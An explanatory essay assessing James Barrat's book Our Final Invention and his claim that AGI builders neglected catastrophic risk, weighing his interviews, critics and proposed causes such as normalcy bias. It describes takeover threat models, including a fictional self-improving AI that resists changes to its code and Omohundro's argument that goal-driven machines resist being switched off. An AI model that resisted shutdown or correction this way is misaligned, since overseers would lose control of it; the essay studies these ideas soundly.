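# James Barrat on why AI researchers neglected safety

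## What Barrat reported about the people building AI

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker. In October 2013 he published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, which warned general readers that advanced AI could drive humanity to extinction. Part of the book reports on scientists and entrepreneurs he had interviewed who wanted to build machines as intelligent as humans. He came away believing that many of them had given the danger little thought or had dismissed it.

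By then he had made films for about twenty years, for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and others. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, lists subjects from the Gospel of Judas to cave diving in the Bahamas. He came to AI through another assignment, a film he was working on in 2000 for the cable channel TLC about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. For it he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. Kurzweil and Brooks were "casually optimistic" about sharing the planet with smarter machines, as Barrat put it in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), but Clarke thought it a matter of time before machines dominated mankind. "Intelligence will win out," Clarke told him, as Barrat recalled in an interview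 with the website Science Book a Day. This went against everything Barrat had thought about AI, he says in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, so he began interviewing AI experts.

The field Barrat reported on was small. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and in 2013 most AI researchers worked on narrower things. AGI builders are the researchers and companies trying to create it; Barrat usually calls them "AI makers" or "AGI makers". Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, noted in his Scientific American review of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*, that they had their own society, journal and conference series. The argument that AI might matter more than any other threat or opportunity was still mostly confined to science fiction and what Baum called a small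 circle of scholars and enthusiasts.

### The Busy Child

Barrat opens the book in a fictional laboratory, where an AI that its makers call the Busy Child runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent, and the gains compound. The AI passes human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. (Starting from human level, that would take about 234 rewrites, or one roughly every twelve minutes.) It is now an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human across most intellectual tasks.

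The British statistician I. J. Good coined the name for this runaway growth, "intelligence explosion". He argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated increases in machine intelligence.

The makers in the story see the intelligence explosion coming and cut the computer off from the internet, but they have never tried to make it friendly towards people. As they raised its intelligence from a cockroach's to a rat's and then an infant's, it "just seemed harmless". By the time friendliness looks necessary, the machine is clever enough to resist anyone who tries to change its code. The story is more forgiving than a charge of recklessness, because the makers' judgement looked sensible at every earlier step.

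It is also fiction, so it isn't evidence about real laboratories. Later in the chapter, Barrat turns to fact and writes that many organisations in many nations are building AGI "with insufficient safeguards". He names seven examples of groups working on designs meant to reach human level: Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA, the US military's research funder. He adds that discussions of AI ethics and technical advances in AI mostly happen "in different worlds". The evidence for that claim has to come from what he reports about the people he met.

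### What he claimed

His report contains three statements of quite different strength, and it is easy to run them together.

Barrat's narrowest claim, on page 158, is that only a minority of the AGI makers he had spoken with had read any work from four sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that was among the first to study how to make AGI safe; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued that goal-driven machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Barrat adds that many of the makers did not know there was a community of people worried about smarter-than-human machines.

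On page 267 Barrat describes a different group, "a minority of people, even some scientists", who were so sure dangerous AI was implausible that they would not discuss it. Gareth John's critical review, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (2016), quotes both passages. Barrat attributes such dismissal to apathy, laziness or informed belief (misspelled "believe" in John's transcription). He then says that almost all of society has failed to explore and monitor the threat.

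Barrat reports that a minority of the builders he met had read the literature on the risk, and that a minority of the people he met were unwilling to talk about it. He therefore describes unfamiliarity much more than refusal, and it overstates his findings to cite him as showing that AI researchers generally refused to discuss the danger. The page 267 remark is also not specifically about builders, since "people, even some scientists" includes many others.

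The third statement is a prediction, and the boldest of the three. Barrat writes that he has no doubt that, unless awareness changes, builders will race from AGI to ASI without enough safeguards to prevent catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many AGI builders have not considered catastrophic risk (the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity, or all of it), or they dismiss it.
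2. They do so for reasons other than good evidence.
3. So AGI will arrive without adequate safeguards.

The second step, where Barrat brings in money and "normalcy bias" (the tendency to play down warnings of a disaster because nothing like it has happened before), is essential to his argument because he needs the neglect to be unjustified. If builders had ignored the risk because they had good grounds for thinking AGI was many decades away, a lack of safeguards in 2013 would have been unremarkable, and there would have been time to develop them. Barrat concedes with the phrase "informed belief" that some people's neglect might have been justified.

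Barrat does not spend long on that possibility. Near the start of the book, he writes that he had become convinced that knowledgeable experts who never questioned AI's safety were suffering from delusions. In *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2014) called him "insufficiently curious" about why people who claim to be AI experts disagree. The complaint seems fair. Barrat does engage with what builders thought in at least one passage, quoted in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, where he writes that AI makers tend to believe intelligent systems will do only what their programmers tell them to do. He answers with Omohundro's argument that such systems will do that and much more. A builder who held the belief Barrat describes had not simply failed to think, but had a technical view that was possibly mistaken.

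Reaching the third step also requires that nobody can add safety late. The Busy Child story dramatises this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI held a similar view. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the brink of disaster and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need the right level of concern from the start.

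If that is correct, what builders believe early on matters a great deal, but it may not be enough. On page 100, in another line that John quotes, Barrat says that the idea of coding a system with permanently safe goals "just seems wishful". If he is right, even builders who had read everything MIRI published could fail, and the "unless" in the page 158 prediction is more optimistic than his view elsewhere.

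### Interviews as evidence

On the first step, the interviews are good evidence that some scientists refused to discuss the subject, since a few refusals are enough to establish this and Barrat was present for them.

Claims about proportions are harder to support, because Barrat chose whom to interview and held conversations instead of asking everyone the same questions. He also published no count of the builders he asked or of those who had read the safety literature, so "a minority" could mean two out of five or five out of forty.

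Reviewers described Barrat's interviewees differently. *Reason*, in a line that Macmillan reprints in *Our Final Invention*, wrote that he had talked to "all the significant American players" trying to build self-improving AGI. *Skeptic* wrote that he had interviewed "all the major AI Dystopians". These descriptions can both be roughly true, because Barrat talked to people building AI and to people worried about it. If *Reason* was right, he could generalise about the field, or at least its American part, without a formal survey, because the field is small and he had met most of its leading people.

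John's list of the thirteen experts behind the book suggests how the mixture might matter. Five of them, Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, James Hughes and Omohundro, together represent all four sources that Barrat used to test awareness. They knew the work because they had produced it. Without these five and Good, who had died before Barrat began looking into his life, seven names remain, and not all of them are AGI builders. Barrat certainly met builders whom John does not list, but the group behind the page 158 sentence could still be quite small.

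Barrat's sample could be biased in either direction. People who agree to talk to a filmmaker about dangerous AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues, in which case Barrat understated the neglect. But he alone judged what his interviewees knew, and he already had a strong view, so he may have overstated it.

The test is also narrow. Someone could have worried about superintelligence after reading Good or the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, or after watching *2001*, without ever opening a MIRI paper. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that MIRI and the Oxford institute were "almost alone" in addressing the problem, so it would have been surprising if most engineers had read the little work in circulation. That they hadn't read it is therefore weak evidence that they hadn't considered the risk. Barrat also reports that "many" didn't know anyone was worried, which is somewhat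 stronger evidence.

Barrat himself had misjudged one researcher's views for years because he relied on the man's published work. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, he recounts that he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Then Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written for a 1998 award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The originator of the idea had reversed his opinion, and probably only Pendleton knew.

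In the same excerpt, Barrat also gives evidence that does not depend on interviews. Good wrote, in his most famous sentence, that people will never have to invent anything else once they have built an ultraintelligent machine, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it. Barrat observes that writers on the subject almost always leave out the proviso. He gives no tally for this either, but readers can check the books and papers themselves, which they can't do with private conversations.

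Two insiders had impressions close to Barrat's. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky said a reasonable level of concern was "way, way beyond" what AI projects then showed. But he belonged to Barrat's camp, and his standard was so demanding that a moderately careful project would have failed it. The Chicago computer scientist David McAllester, whom Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Those academics dismissed the prospect of AGI, so they had no reason to plan for its dangers, but Barrat's claim is about the people trying to build it.

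### What he conceded in interviews

Barrat was kinder to AI researchers when promoting the book. When Smithsonian magazine asked why nobody had done more, he gave his reasons, then said "a lot of A.I. makers are doing something", pointing to the scientists who advised MIRI. Later in the interview he said that people who program AI "are aware of the safety issues" and want to help with safeguards. He went further with Science Book a Day, saying that the many AI researchers he had interviewed supported the book and that "they know the safety issues better than anyone".

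The first remark fits the book well enough. MIRI's advisers belong to the minority who had read the work, though "a lot" is generous. The second remark fits only if "safety issues" covers more than catastrophe. It may, since in both interviews Barrat moved freely between superintelligence and more immediate problems such as government surveillance. His example of programmers who wanted to help was again MIRI, which is not a typical group of programmers.

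Barrat's remark to Science Book a Day that researchers know the issues better than anyone is hard to reconcile with page 158, where he says most of them haven't read about the issues. Both can be true only if he meant different people, which is the likeliest explanation. In the interview he was perhaps thinking of the theorists who supported him, and on page 158 of the people building AI. The page 158 sentence deserves more weight because it is specific and he wrote it at leisure, whereas the interviewer had just asked him how researchers had received the book. But if he had kept a careful tally, he probably wouldn't have described his interviewees in such opposite terms within a few weeks of publication, which is a reason to treat his phrase "a minority" as an impression.

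### Gareth John's objections

John, a self-described layman, agreed with Barrat that AI could lead to disaster. His review appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, one of the four sources that Barrat said AI builders had not read. He made two complaints relevant to Barrat's report about researchers.

One objection is that Barrat had settled his conclusion in advance. John called the book a "rhetorical tract" and quoted lines from it as evidence, including one in which humanity avoids an intelligence explosion only "by some fluke". The lines do show that Barrat had made up his mind, and he has not softened his view since. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his later book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, he claims that a superintelligence will likely take steps to destroy humanity.

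The complaint is less convincing as an account of how Barrat reached his view. He says he started out "drunk with AI's potential" and changed his mind after talking to Clarke. His strong opinion also doesn't mean he was wrong to report that a given engineer had never heard of MIRI. The complaint matters here because so much rests on Barrat's own selection and summary, with no transcripts or figures for a sceptical reader to check them against.

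John also complains that Barrat contradicts himself. On page 66 Barrat writes of "a vigorous debate among computer scientists", but on page 158 he says that most people building AI have not read those who are raising the alarm. John asks how a field can be arguing about something it has not heard of.

The contradiction mostly goes away on a closer reading. John himself describes the debate on page 66 as being about one design question, whether basing an AI's architecture on the human brain would solve problems or create them. An engineer could argue hard about that without having read anything by Omohundro. The debate is also among "computer scientists", a far larger group than the AGI makers Barrat had met, and it could be vigorous even if few people took part.

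However, that answer creates a problem for Barrat. If researchers could argue about whether a design was safe without knowing the specialist literature, even an exact count of who had read it would not show who had thought about the danger.

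## The researchers he quotes and how the field answered

Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig and Ben Goertzel, four of the best-known researchers Barrat names, have all stated their views on AI publicly. Each had given some thought to whether machines as clever as people would be dangerous, so none fits the description of a builder who had never considered it.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge, so he sees no contest coming between them. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that, in Kurzweil's view, people will add computer implants to their brains and eventually move their minds into computers. Superintelligence would then be at least partly human, which in theory would make it safe. Kurzweil also thinks enhancement will improve people's characters. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that they will be funnier and better at music, and will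 show more of "all the things that we value in humans."

Barrat replies that "we humans aren't reliably safe" to begin with. He says that nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence increases, and that people have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack. He warns that superintelligence could be an "aggression multiplier".

This argument works against the claim that a merger would guarantee safety, but less well against the claim that it would help. In his first chapter, Barrat says that a machine will have no "inherited friendliness", since it didn't evolve in an environment that rewarded empathy. An enhanced person would have inherited some, so by Barrat's reasoning such a person would probably be safer than a machine built from nothing, though they might still be dangerous. The larger problem with Kurzweil's view is timing, because a merger protects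 nobody if a machine reaches superintelligence before the implants work.

Barrat also said that Kurzweil "anticipated only good things" from such AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, objected in his review of the book that Kurzweil had given a whole chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to risks. Baum, in his Scientific American review, grants that Kurzweil acknowledges the dangers but complains that his tone leaves the false impression that "all is well". Baum's complaint is more accurate than Barrat's, because Kurzweil did consider the risks and remained optimistic, which may have been poor judgement.

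### Brooks and the harmless robot

Barrat remembers Brooks insisting that intelligent robots would be allies, not threats. Brooks set out his reasons in a November 2014 essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which the website Robohub republished. By then he had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was running a second robot company. He was responding to a series of alarmed articles prompted mainly by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he doesn't mention Barrat.

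Brooks thought the alarm came from mistaking progress in deep learning, in which programs learn patterns from many examples, for progress towards a machine with intentions. A program can learn to pick out cats without knowing what a cat is. The Roomba, which he considered perhaps the most intentional robot in the world, does not know that people or houses exist. Faster computers alone would not produce a machine with intentions. Winged aircraft flew for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematical understanding. Brooks put malevolent AI at least a few hundred years away. He wrote that with spectacular luck, thirty years might produce an AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that worrying in the meantime was "an immense waste of time".

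MIRI answered him in January 2015, in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It replied that people who worry about AGI make no claim about the Roomba or any other narrow system, so the Roomba's limits don't count against their view. They also don't need to believe that AGI is close. Bostrom thought the experts in a 2013 survey had given too little weight to late dates. He wanted to start early because safe AGI is probably harder to build than AGI. If AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250, there would still be reason to worry, because AGI would arrive first.

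MIRI also argued that a machine can be dangerous without being malevolent, and quoted a reply to Brooks by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. For example, a machine told only to deliver a parcel fast has no reason to slow down for pedestrians. MIRI's real-life example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty software.

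Brooks undercut his own argument about timing. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than amateurs, and concluded that everyone was guessing, yet he told his readers to relax. Sotala pointed out in a comment that if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, nobody knows that it is far off. Brooks had good reasons to doubt that it was near, but they don't justify a timescale of "centuries", which now looks far too long for intellectual work, though less so for robots. He still held his view some years later, when he told the writer Martin Ford in an interview that there was nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect", so he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon.

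Brooks began his essay with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and argued against the idea that AI would be malevolent, which Barrat had already rejected. In his first chapter, Barrat calls it a fallacy to expect an AI to be homicidal like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, and says that a superintelligence won't have to hate people to destroy them.

Brooks's case also shows a weakness in the reading test on page 158. He would have passed it by 2014, since he cites the Armstrong and Sotala study as MIRI's work, but he missed the main argument. Barrat's count of who had read the literature could therefore have made the builders look better informed than they were.

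### Norvig and the secret project

Norvig, who was Google's director of research, denied that Google was trying to build AGI. Peter McCluskey, in his Bayesian Investor review, reports that Barrat claims Google must have had such a project despite the denials. If it did, Google's engineers were among the AGI builders Barrat was accusing.

Norvig had been deflecting this suspicion for years. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) describes a talk he gave at Google after telling Norvig that people in the AGI community suspected a secret effort. Norvig introduced him with a joke, which Goertzel reconstructed from memory. In the joke, Google's co-founder Larry Page asked whether they should be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig added human-level intelligence to the company's planning spreadsheet, under the year 2030. He first had to modify the software because it didn't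 go that far into the future. Within an hour, someone had scheduled the Macintosh version for ninety days later.

Goertzel took the denial as sincere. He believed Google had no serious AGI project, and had looked for evidence to the contrary without finding any. He thought a hidden project would need either dozens of scientists trained as "really good actors" or a team that the research staff knew nothing about. He also thought Google's usual approach of heavy coding and huge data sets was wrong for AGI. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it".

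Barrat's evidence that Google had a secret AGI project, according to McCluskey, was that Google thought something like AGI would be desirable. McCluskey objects that the obvious conclusion is that Google did not yet think it had the skill to work on AGI usefully. McCluskey is right that Barrat's inference fails. Page had talked openly about wanting a search engine that would "understand everything in the world", and he would have wanted that whether or not a team was secretly building it. A denial can't settle the matter either, since a company with a secret project would also issue one, but Barrat still needed some positive sign of a project beyond Google's desire for AGI. Barrat nonetheless told Smithsonian magazine that achieving AGI was "job number one" for Google.

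In January 2014, about three months after the book came out, Google bought the London company DeepMind. According to the publisher's description of Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had vowed to build a machine that could do anything the human brain could do. The purchase supports Barrat's view of what Google wanted. It is also slight evidence against a secret project, because a company well advanced on its own AGI would have had less need to buy another team. Goertzel's forecast, by then more than six years old, had held up better than Barrat's inference. Barrat was probably wrong about what Google was doing in 2013, but the purchase meant that this soon made little difference.

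Norvig knew about the danger. The third edition (2010) of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Russell, has several pages on the risks of AI that cite both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Goertzel made a better criticism of him, half in jest, when he suggested that putting human-level AI 23 years off might be a way of calling it "Somebody else's problem!" In 2023, seven years before the forecast date of 2030, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that AGI "Is Already Here". Marcus (2023) disputed this in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

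### Goertzel, who knew the arguments

Goertzel ran Novamente, one of the seven groups on Barrat's list, and by 2013 he had been arguing with the people at MIRI for years. In 2012 he and Bostrom organised a conference at Oxford on the impacts of AGI.

Goertzel gave his view of the danger in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a 2010 essay reprinted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. (The Singularity Institute was later renamed MIRI.) The "Scary Idea" was that if he or anyone else trying to build advanced AGI succeeded, they would very likely end the human race. Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so critics had to construct it themselves. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast. The values of most possible minds don't fit with human ones, so the resulting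 mind's values probably won't either, and it won't keep humans around. He thought the reasoning made sense given the premises, but he didn't accept them. He did agree that advanced AGI carried significant risks.

Five years later, in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel agreed with much of what Bostrom argued. He expected human-level AGI within one or two decades, and thought a world-transforming superintelligence would follow in well under sixteen years. He wrote that the arguments for catastrophe had "some logical foundation" but that their supporters exaggerated them. In his view, they showed that a terrible outcome was possible, then talked as though they had shown it was likely. He thought they also treated a danger of machines built to maximise a reward as a danger of AI in general.

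The complaint about likelihood applies to Barrat, who promises in his first chapter to explain why extinction is "not just possible, but likely" without very careful preparation. The complaint about design is harder to assess. Goertzel favoured other designs, so he had a stake in those being safer, and he did more to describe a different picture of intelligence than to show that machines built on it would behave safely.

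Goertzel knew about the risk and accepted a fair part of the argument, but he went on building. This is another difficulty for Barrat, because the warning on page 158 suggests that builders would take more care if they knew about the risk, and awareness may change their behavior less than he hoped.

### The exceptions

Barrat's main exceptions to the neglect of safety are Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In passages quoted on Goodreads, Omohundro applies his argument about goal-driven machines even to a chess-playing robot, which he says will resist being turned off unless its makers design it very carefully. Yudkowsky warns that the path to catastrophe is "the mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly".

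Omohundro was a builder as well as a critic. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was also on Barrat's list of seven. He proposed what Barrat calls a "scaffolding" approach, in which a provably safe AI helps to build the next one and ensures that it is safe too, and each new AI does the same for its successor. So the heads of two of the seven groups, Omohundro and Goertzel, had thought about safety far more than most people in AI. But neither had nearly as much money as Google or DARPA, and Barrat could fairly answer that the careful builders were unlikely to win a race.

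### What reviewers made of it

Baum's October 2013 review supports part of Barrat's report. He wrote that most AI researchers "dismiss the idea of an AI takeover" and that even those working on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when. Barrat was convinced of trouble, but Baum said "I'm not so sure", since AI might not turn out as transformative as Barrat expected. Baum still thought the possibility alone deserved serious attention, and he rated a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact. His main criticism was that the book was weak on solutions, which got only about half a chapter.

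Muehlhauser praised Barrat's research but had a related worry, that the book would leave readers feeling hopeless. Barrat does little to prevent this, and at one point quotes Woody Allen's joke that mankind must choose between despair and total extinction.

The psychologist Gary Marcus challenged the argument itself in a New Yorker essay of October 2013, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oxford Martin School reprinted. He called it a "glib presumption" that any sufficiently complex machine with goals will try to preserve itself and gather resources. His counterexample was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, which had never tried to gather resources. The example is weak because Deep Blue considered only chess positions, while Omohundro's argument is about machines that could work out that a power cut would lose them the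 game. Marcus partly conceded this. He wrote that computers' goals might change once they can reprogram themselves, so nobody could simply dismiss the risk, and that "Barrat is right to ask". He took this view even though he expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as the two decades or less that Kurzweil predicted.

The warmest praise came from people with ties to MIRI. In endorsements that Macmillan prints, Muehlhauser calls the book the best yet written on the century's most important problem, and Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute whom Barrat interviewed, compares it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that warned Americans about pesticides. Baum, whose review was mostly friendly, discloses that he knew Barrat, that the book cites his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. These ties don't make them wrong, and they knew the subject better than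 most reviewers. But they already believed that the field was neglecting the risk, so their approval adds little independent support for Barrat's account of that neglect.

No mainstream AI researcher of the time seems to have answered the charge of neglect directly, but several dismissed the fear itself. Dechter wrote in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried", but this was in January 2013, before the book appeared, and he was replying to a newspaper article by the philosopher Huw Price. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told the magazine that even framing the matter as a debate was a mistake because it was really about religion, a position close to the refusal Barrat describes on page 267.

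Other researchers were less sure. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, writes in an undated essay, *What about the Singularity?*, that on some days the technologies he works with "scare the daylights out of me". In 2014 Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in writing *Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines*. The article made much the same accusation as Barrat, though it was not a reply to him.

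## Normalcy bias, money and other explanations for the neglect

Barrat has suggested at least five reasons why AI builders have neglected the risk. When Smithsonian magazine asked why nobody had done more, he said that some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, that many AI makers win DARPA contracts and don't want to raise "issues they consider political", and that normalcy bias was "definitely part of it". Later in the interview he called profit the main motivation for the race to AGI. He told Mountain Beltway that films have "inoculated us from real concern".

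### Money and films

Barrat describes the product that AI companies hope to sell as a virtual human brain at the price of a computer. Buyers could set thousands of PhD-quality brains to work around the clock on new drugs or weapons. In 2017 he cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI and automation would create $10 trillion to $25 trillion of value by 2025, and said such sums almost guaranteed development "with haste, not stewardship".

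That explains why a company would hurry, but not why its engineers would think AGI safe, because a company that took the danger seriously might still race if it expected its rivals to go ahead anyway. Profit can explain what builders believed only if self-interest led them to believe whatever paid them. Yampolskiy (2021) makes this claim in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that a man has trouble understanding something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies. But he says the oil companies dismissed worries about the climate "despite knowing better", which is lying rather than self-deception.

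The DARPA explanation also concerns what researchers say, since one who avoids a political subject may still be privately alarmed. Barrat gave the magazine no example of anyone who had kept quiet for this reason. A review from Air University Press observes that he draws "sinister conclusions" from DARPA's funding aims and from secrecy at companies like Google. Yampolskiy offers more concrete evidence. He reports that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried about its effect on future funding for AI research. So at least some senior people thought that talk of dangerous AI could cost the field money. Yampolskiy doesn't say how many, or whether any worked for DARPA.

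The film explanation is weaker. Barrat says that because humans usually beat the machines in films, audiences think "the peril is under control". In his first chapter he contrasts this with real life, where a team of superintelligences would "mop the floor with the humans". But he says films have inoculated the general public, and he gives no sign that engineers judge their own systems by how films end. Films could just as easily frighten people. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) suggests that someone who has just watched killer robots destroy the world may think AI more dangerous. Films more likely affected researchers by making the subject embarrassing. Yampolskiy's list of sceptics' insults includes "Terminator-like fantasies", and a scientist who expected that reaction had a reason to keep quiet.

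### What normalcy bias means

The term "normalcy bias" comes from disaster research. In the Time article *How to Get Out Alive*, Ripley (2005) quotes Michael Lindell, who studied hazards at Texas A&M University. Lindell says most people never live through a disaster, so the most reasonable reaction to one is to think "This can't possibly be happening to me". He sees the same tendency when officials tell whole populations to evacuate.

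Floods provide a clear case of normalcy bias. In *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, residents said they hadn't understood the danger because they had never experienced widespread flooding. "We had never seen such a flood in our lives", one said, and they had thought they could save themselves by going up to the roof. Managers, too, had found it hard to imagine extensive damage. Some offices stayed open and put a few sandbags beside the broken edges of a dam, which may have reassured onlookers. Earlier false warnings had also made people sceptical, just as decades of failed predictions gave AI researchers a fair reason to discount the next one.

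People often repeat that about 80 percent of us show normalcy bias in a disaster. The usual source, io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, gives about 70 percent and names no study. It lists Time among its sources, so the number may come from Ripley's article there. She writes that 10 to 15 percent of people stay calm and act, another 15 percent or less "freak out", and the rest do very little, which leaves roughly 70 percent or more. But she is describing people who are "stunned and bewildered" in the middle of a disaster, a phrase she takes from the psychologist John Leach. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, attributes such freezing to limits on how quickly the mind can respond. Neither percentage measures how many people disbelieve a warning years in advance, so neither is useful for judging AI researchers.

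Barrat's version of the bias appears in Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, a Washington Post column based on an interview with him. It is the belief that if something awful hasn't happened yet, it probably won't. Applied to AGI, this is a mistake, and Bayes' rule shows why. Evidence should change a person's mind only if it is likelier under one hypothesis than under another. No AGI had ever existed, so the record was bound to contain no AGI disasters:

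P(no AGI disaster so far | AGI is dangerous) = P(no AGI disaster so far | AGI is safe) = 1

The clean record therefore fits both hypotheses equally well and should not reassure anyone. Barrat lacks evidence that builders reasoned this way. Miller writes that he "surmised" it.

The warning may also have been poor. Mileti and Peek (2000), who reviewed research on public responses to warnings of nuclear power plant emergencies, found that whether people protect themselves depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them. If Goertzel was right that nobody had set out the argument about AGI clearly, some builders may have ignored the warning because it was unclear.

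### Four researchers who say "I'm not worried"

Suppose Barrat asks four AGI builders about the danger and all of them give that answer.

Anna has never heard the argument, so she is uninformed rather than biased. Very clever people have been in her position. Barrat reproduces a passage in which I. J. Good mentions the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Bowden overlooked the possibility that, for perhaps twice the cost, the same machine could be far more intelligent than any man. Explaining the argument to Anna would test whether ignorance explains her answer. She should then either start to worry or raise an objection.

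Suppose a researcher fears losing his grant. If he is hiding his views on AI's dangers, he would probably answer differently in an anonymous survey or after the grant ended. If the grant has changed his views, an anonymous survey won't reveal its influence. Detecting that influence would require comparing many researchers with and without such funding, and even then the result could mislead, because people who see no danger may be more likely to apply.

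Suppose Carla shows normalcy bias: she isn't worried about AI because it has never caused a disaster. Hearing about a precedent, such as Knight Capital's trading losses, should then make her much more worried, even though those losses are very weak evidence about AGI. Availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) would look similar, except that a vivid film should frighten her too. A film shouldn't affect someone who relies on the historical record, because it isn't a precedent.

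David has studied the argument and disagrees that a fast intelligence explosion will happen. The Knight Capital story should not change his mind, but evidence that AI was rapidly speeding up its own improvement should. He should also be able to state the argument in a form that its supporters accept.

Barrat's hope that awareness would change builders' behaviour depends on there being many people like Anna, but what he told Miller suggests there were few. He had talked to dozens of people in the field and found that everyone knew of the potential risk but nobody spent any time on it. That fits page 158 only if they knew of the danger without having read about it. Many researchers assumed they would be able to build "friendly AI", and most of them admitted, when he pressed them, that this was wishful thinking.

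These people granted that AGI could go wrong but assumed it wouldn't, so they resemble none of the four. Their assumption is an example of optimism bias, the tendency to rate good outcomes as more likely than the evidence supports. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics site at the University of Texas, described another tendency in 2025 that might apply to them. People give more weight to tangible losses, such as a job or a company, than to abstract ones, such as a takeover by a machine that doesn't exist yet. Either explanation fits Barrat's report better than normalcy bias does.

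Barrat also told Miller that it was "alarming how many" highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses to flee to if everything went wrong. People who buy such houses are not assuming that life will go on as usual. But the houses would be little protection against a superintelligence, so perhaps their owners had some other disaster in mind.

### How far away AGI seemed

Barrat helped collect the best evidence on whether builders ignored the danger because they thought AGI was remote. He and Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended AGI-11, the 2011 meeting of the AGI conference series. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90 percent before 2100.

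In 2017 Barrat told Mountain Beltway that he had polled some AI makers several years earlier and that their mean date was 2045. He presumably meant this poll. The mean can only be rough, because respondents chose among broad periods such as 2030 to 2049, and the answer "never" can't be included in an average.

People who answer a survey about AGI after a conference on AGI are probably more enthusiastic about it than most researchers. But they are also close to the group Barrat accused of neglecting safety. If someone expected AGI within nineteen years, the belief that it was far off can't explain their neglect. Normalcy bias doesn't explain it well either, because they were predicting one of the most abrupt changes in human history.

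About 85 percent of the respondents agreed that AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind". This again suggests optimism, but the question allowed only "true" or "false". Someone who gave AGI a 90 percent chance of ending poverty and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could reasonably have chosen "true". In many of their comments, respondents criticised the survey's structure.

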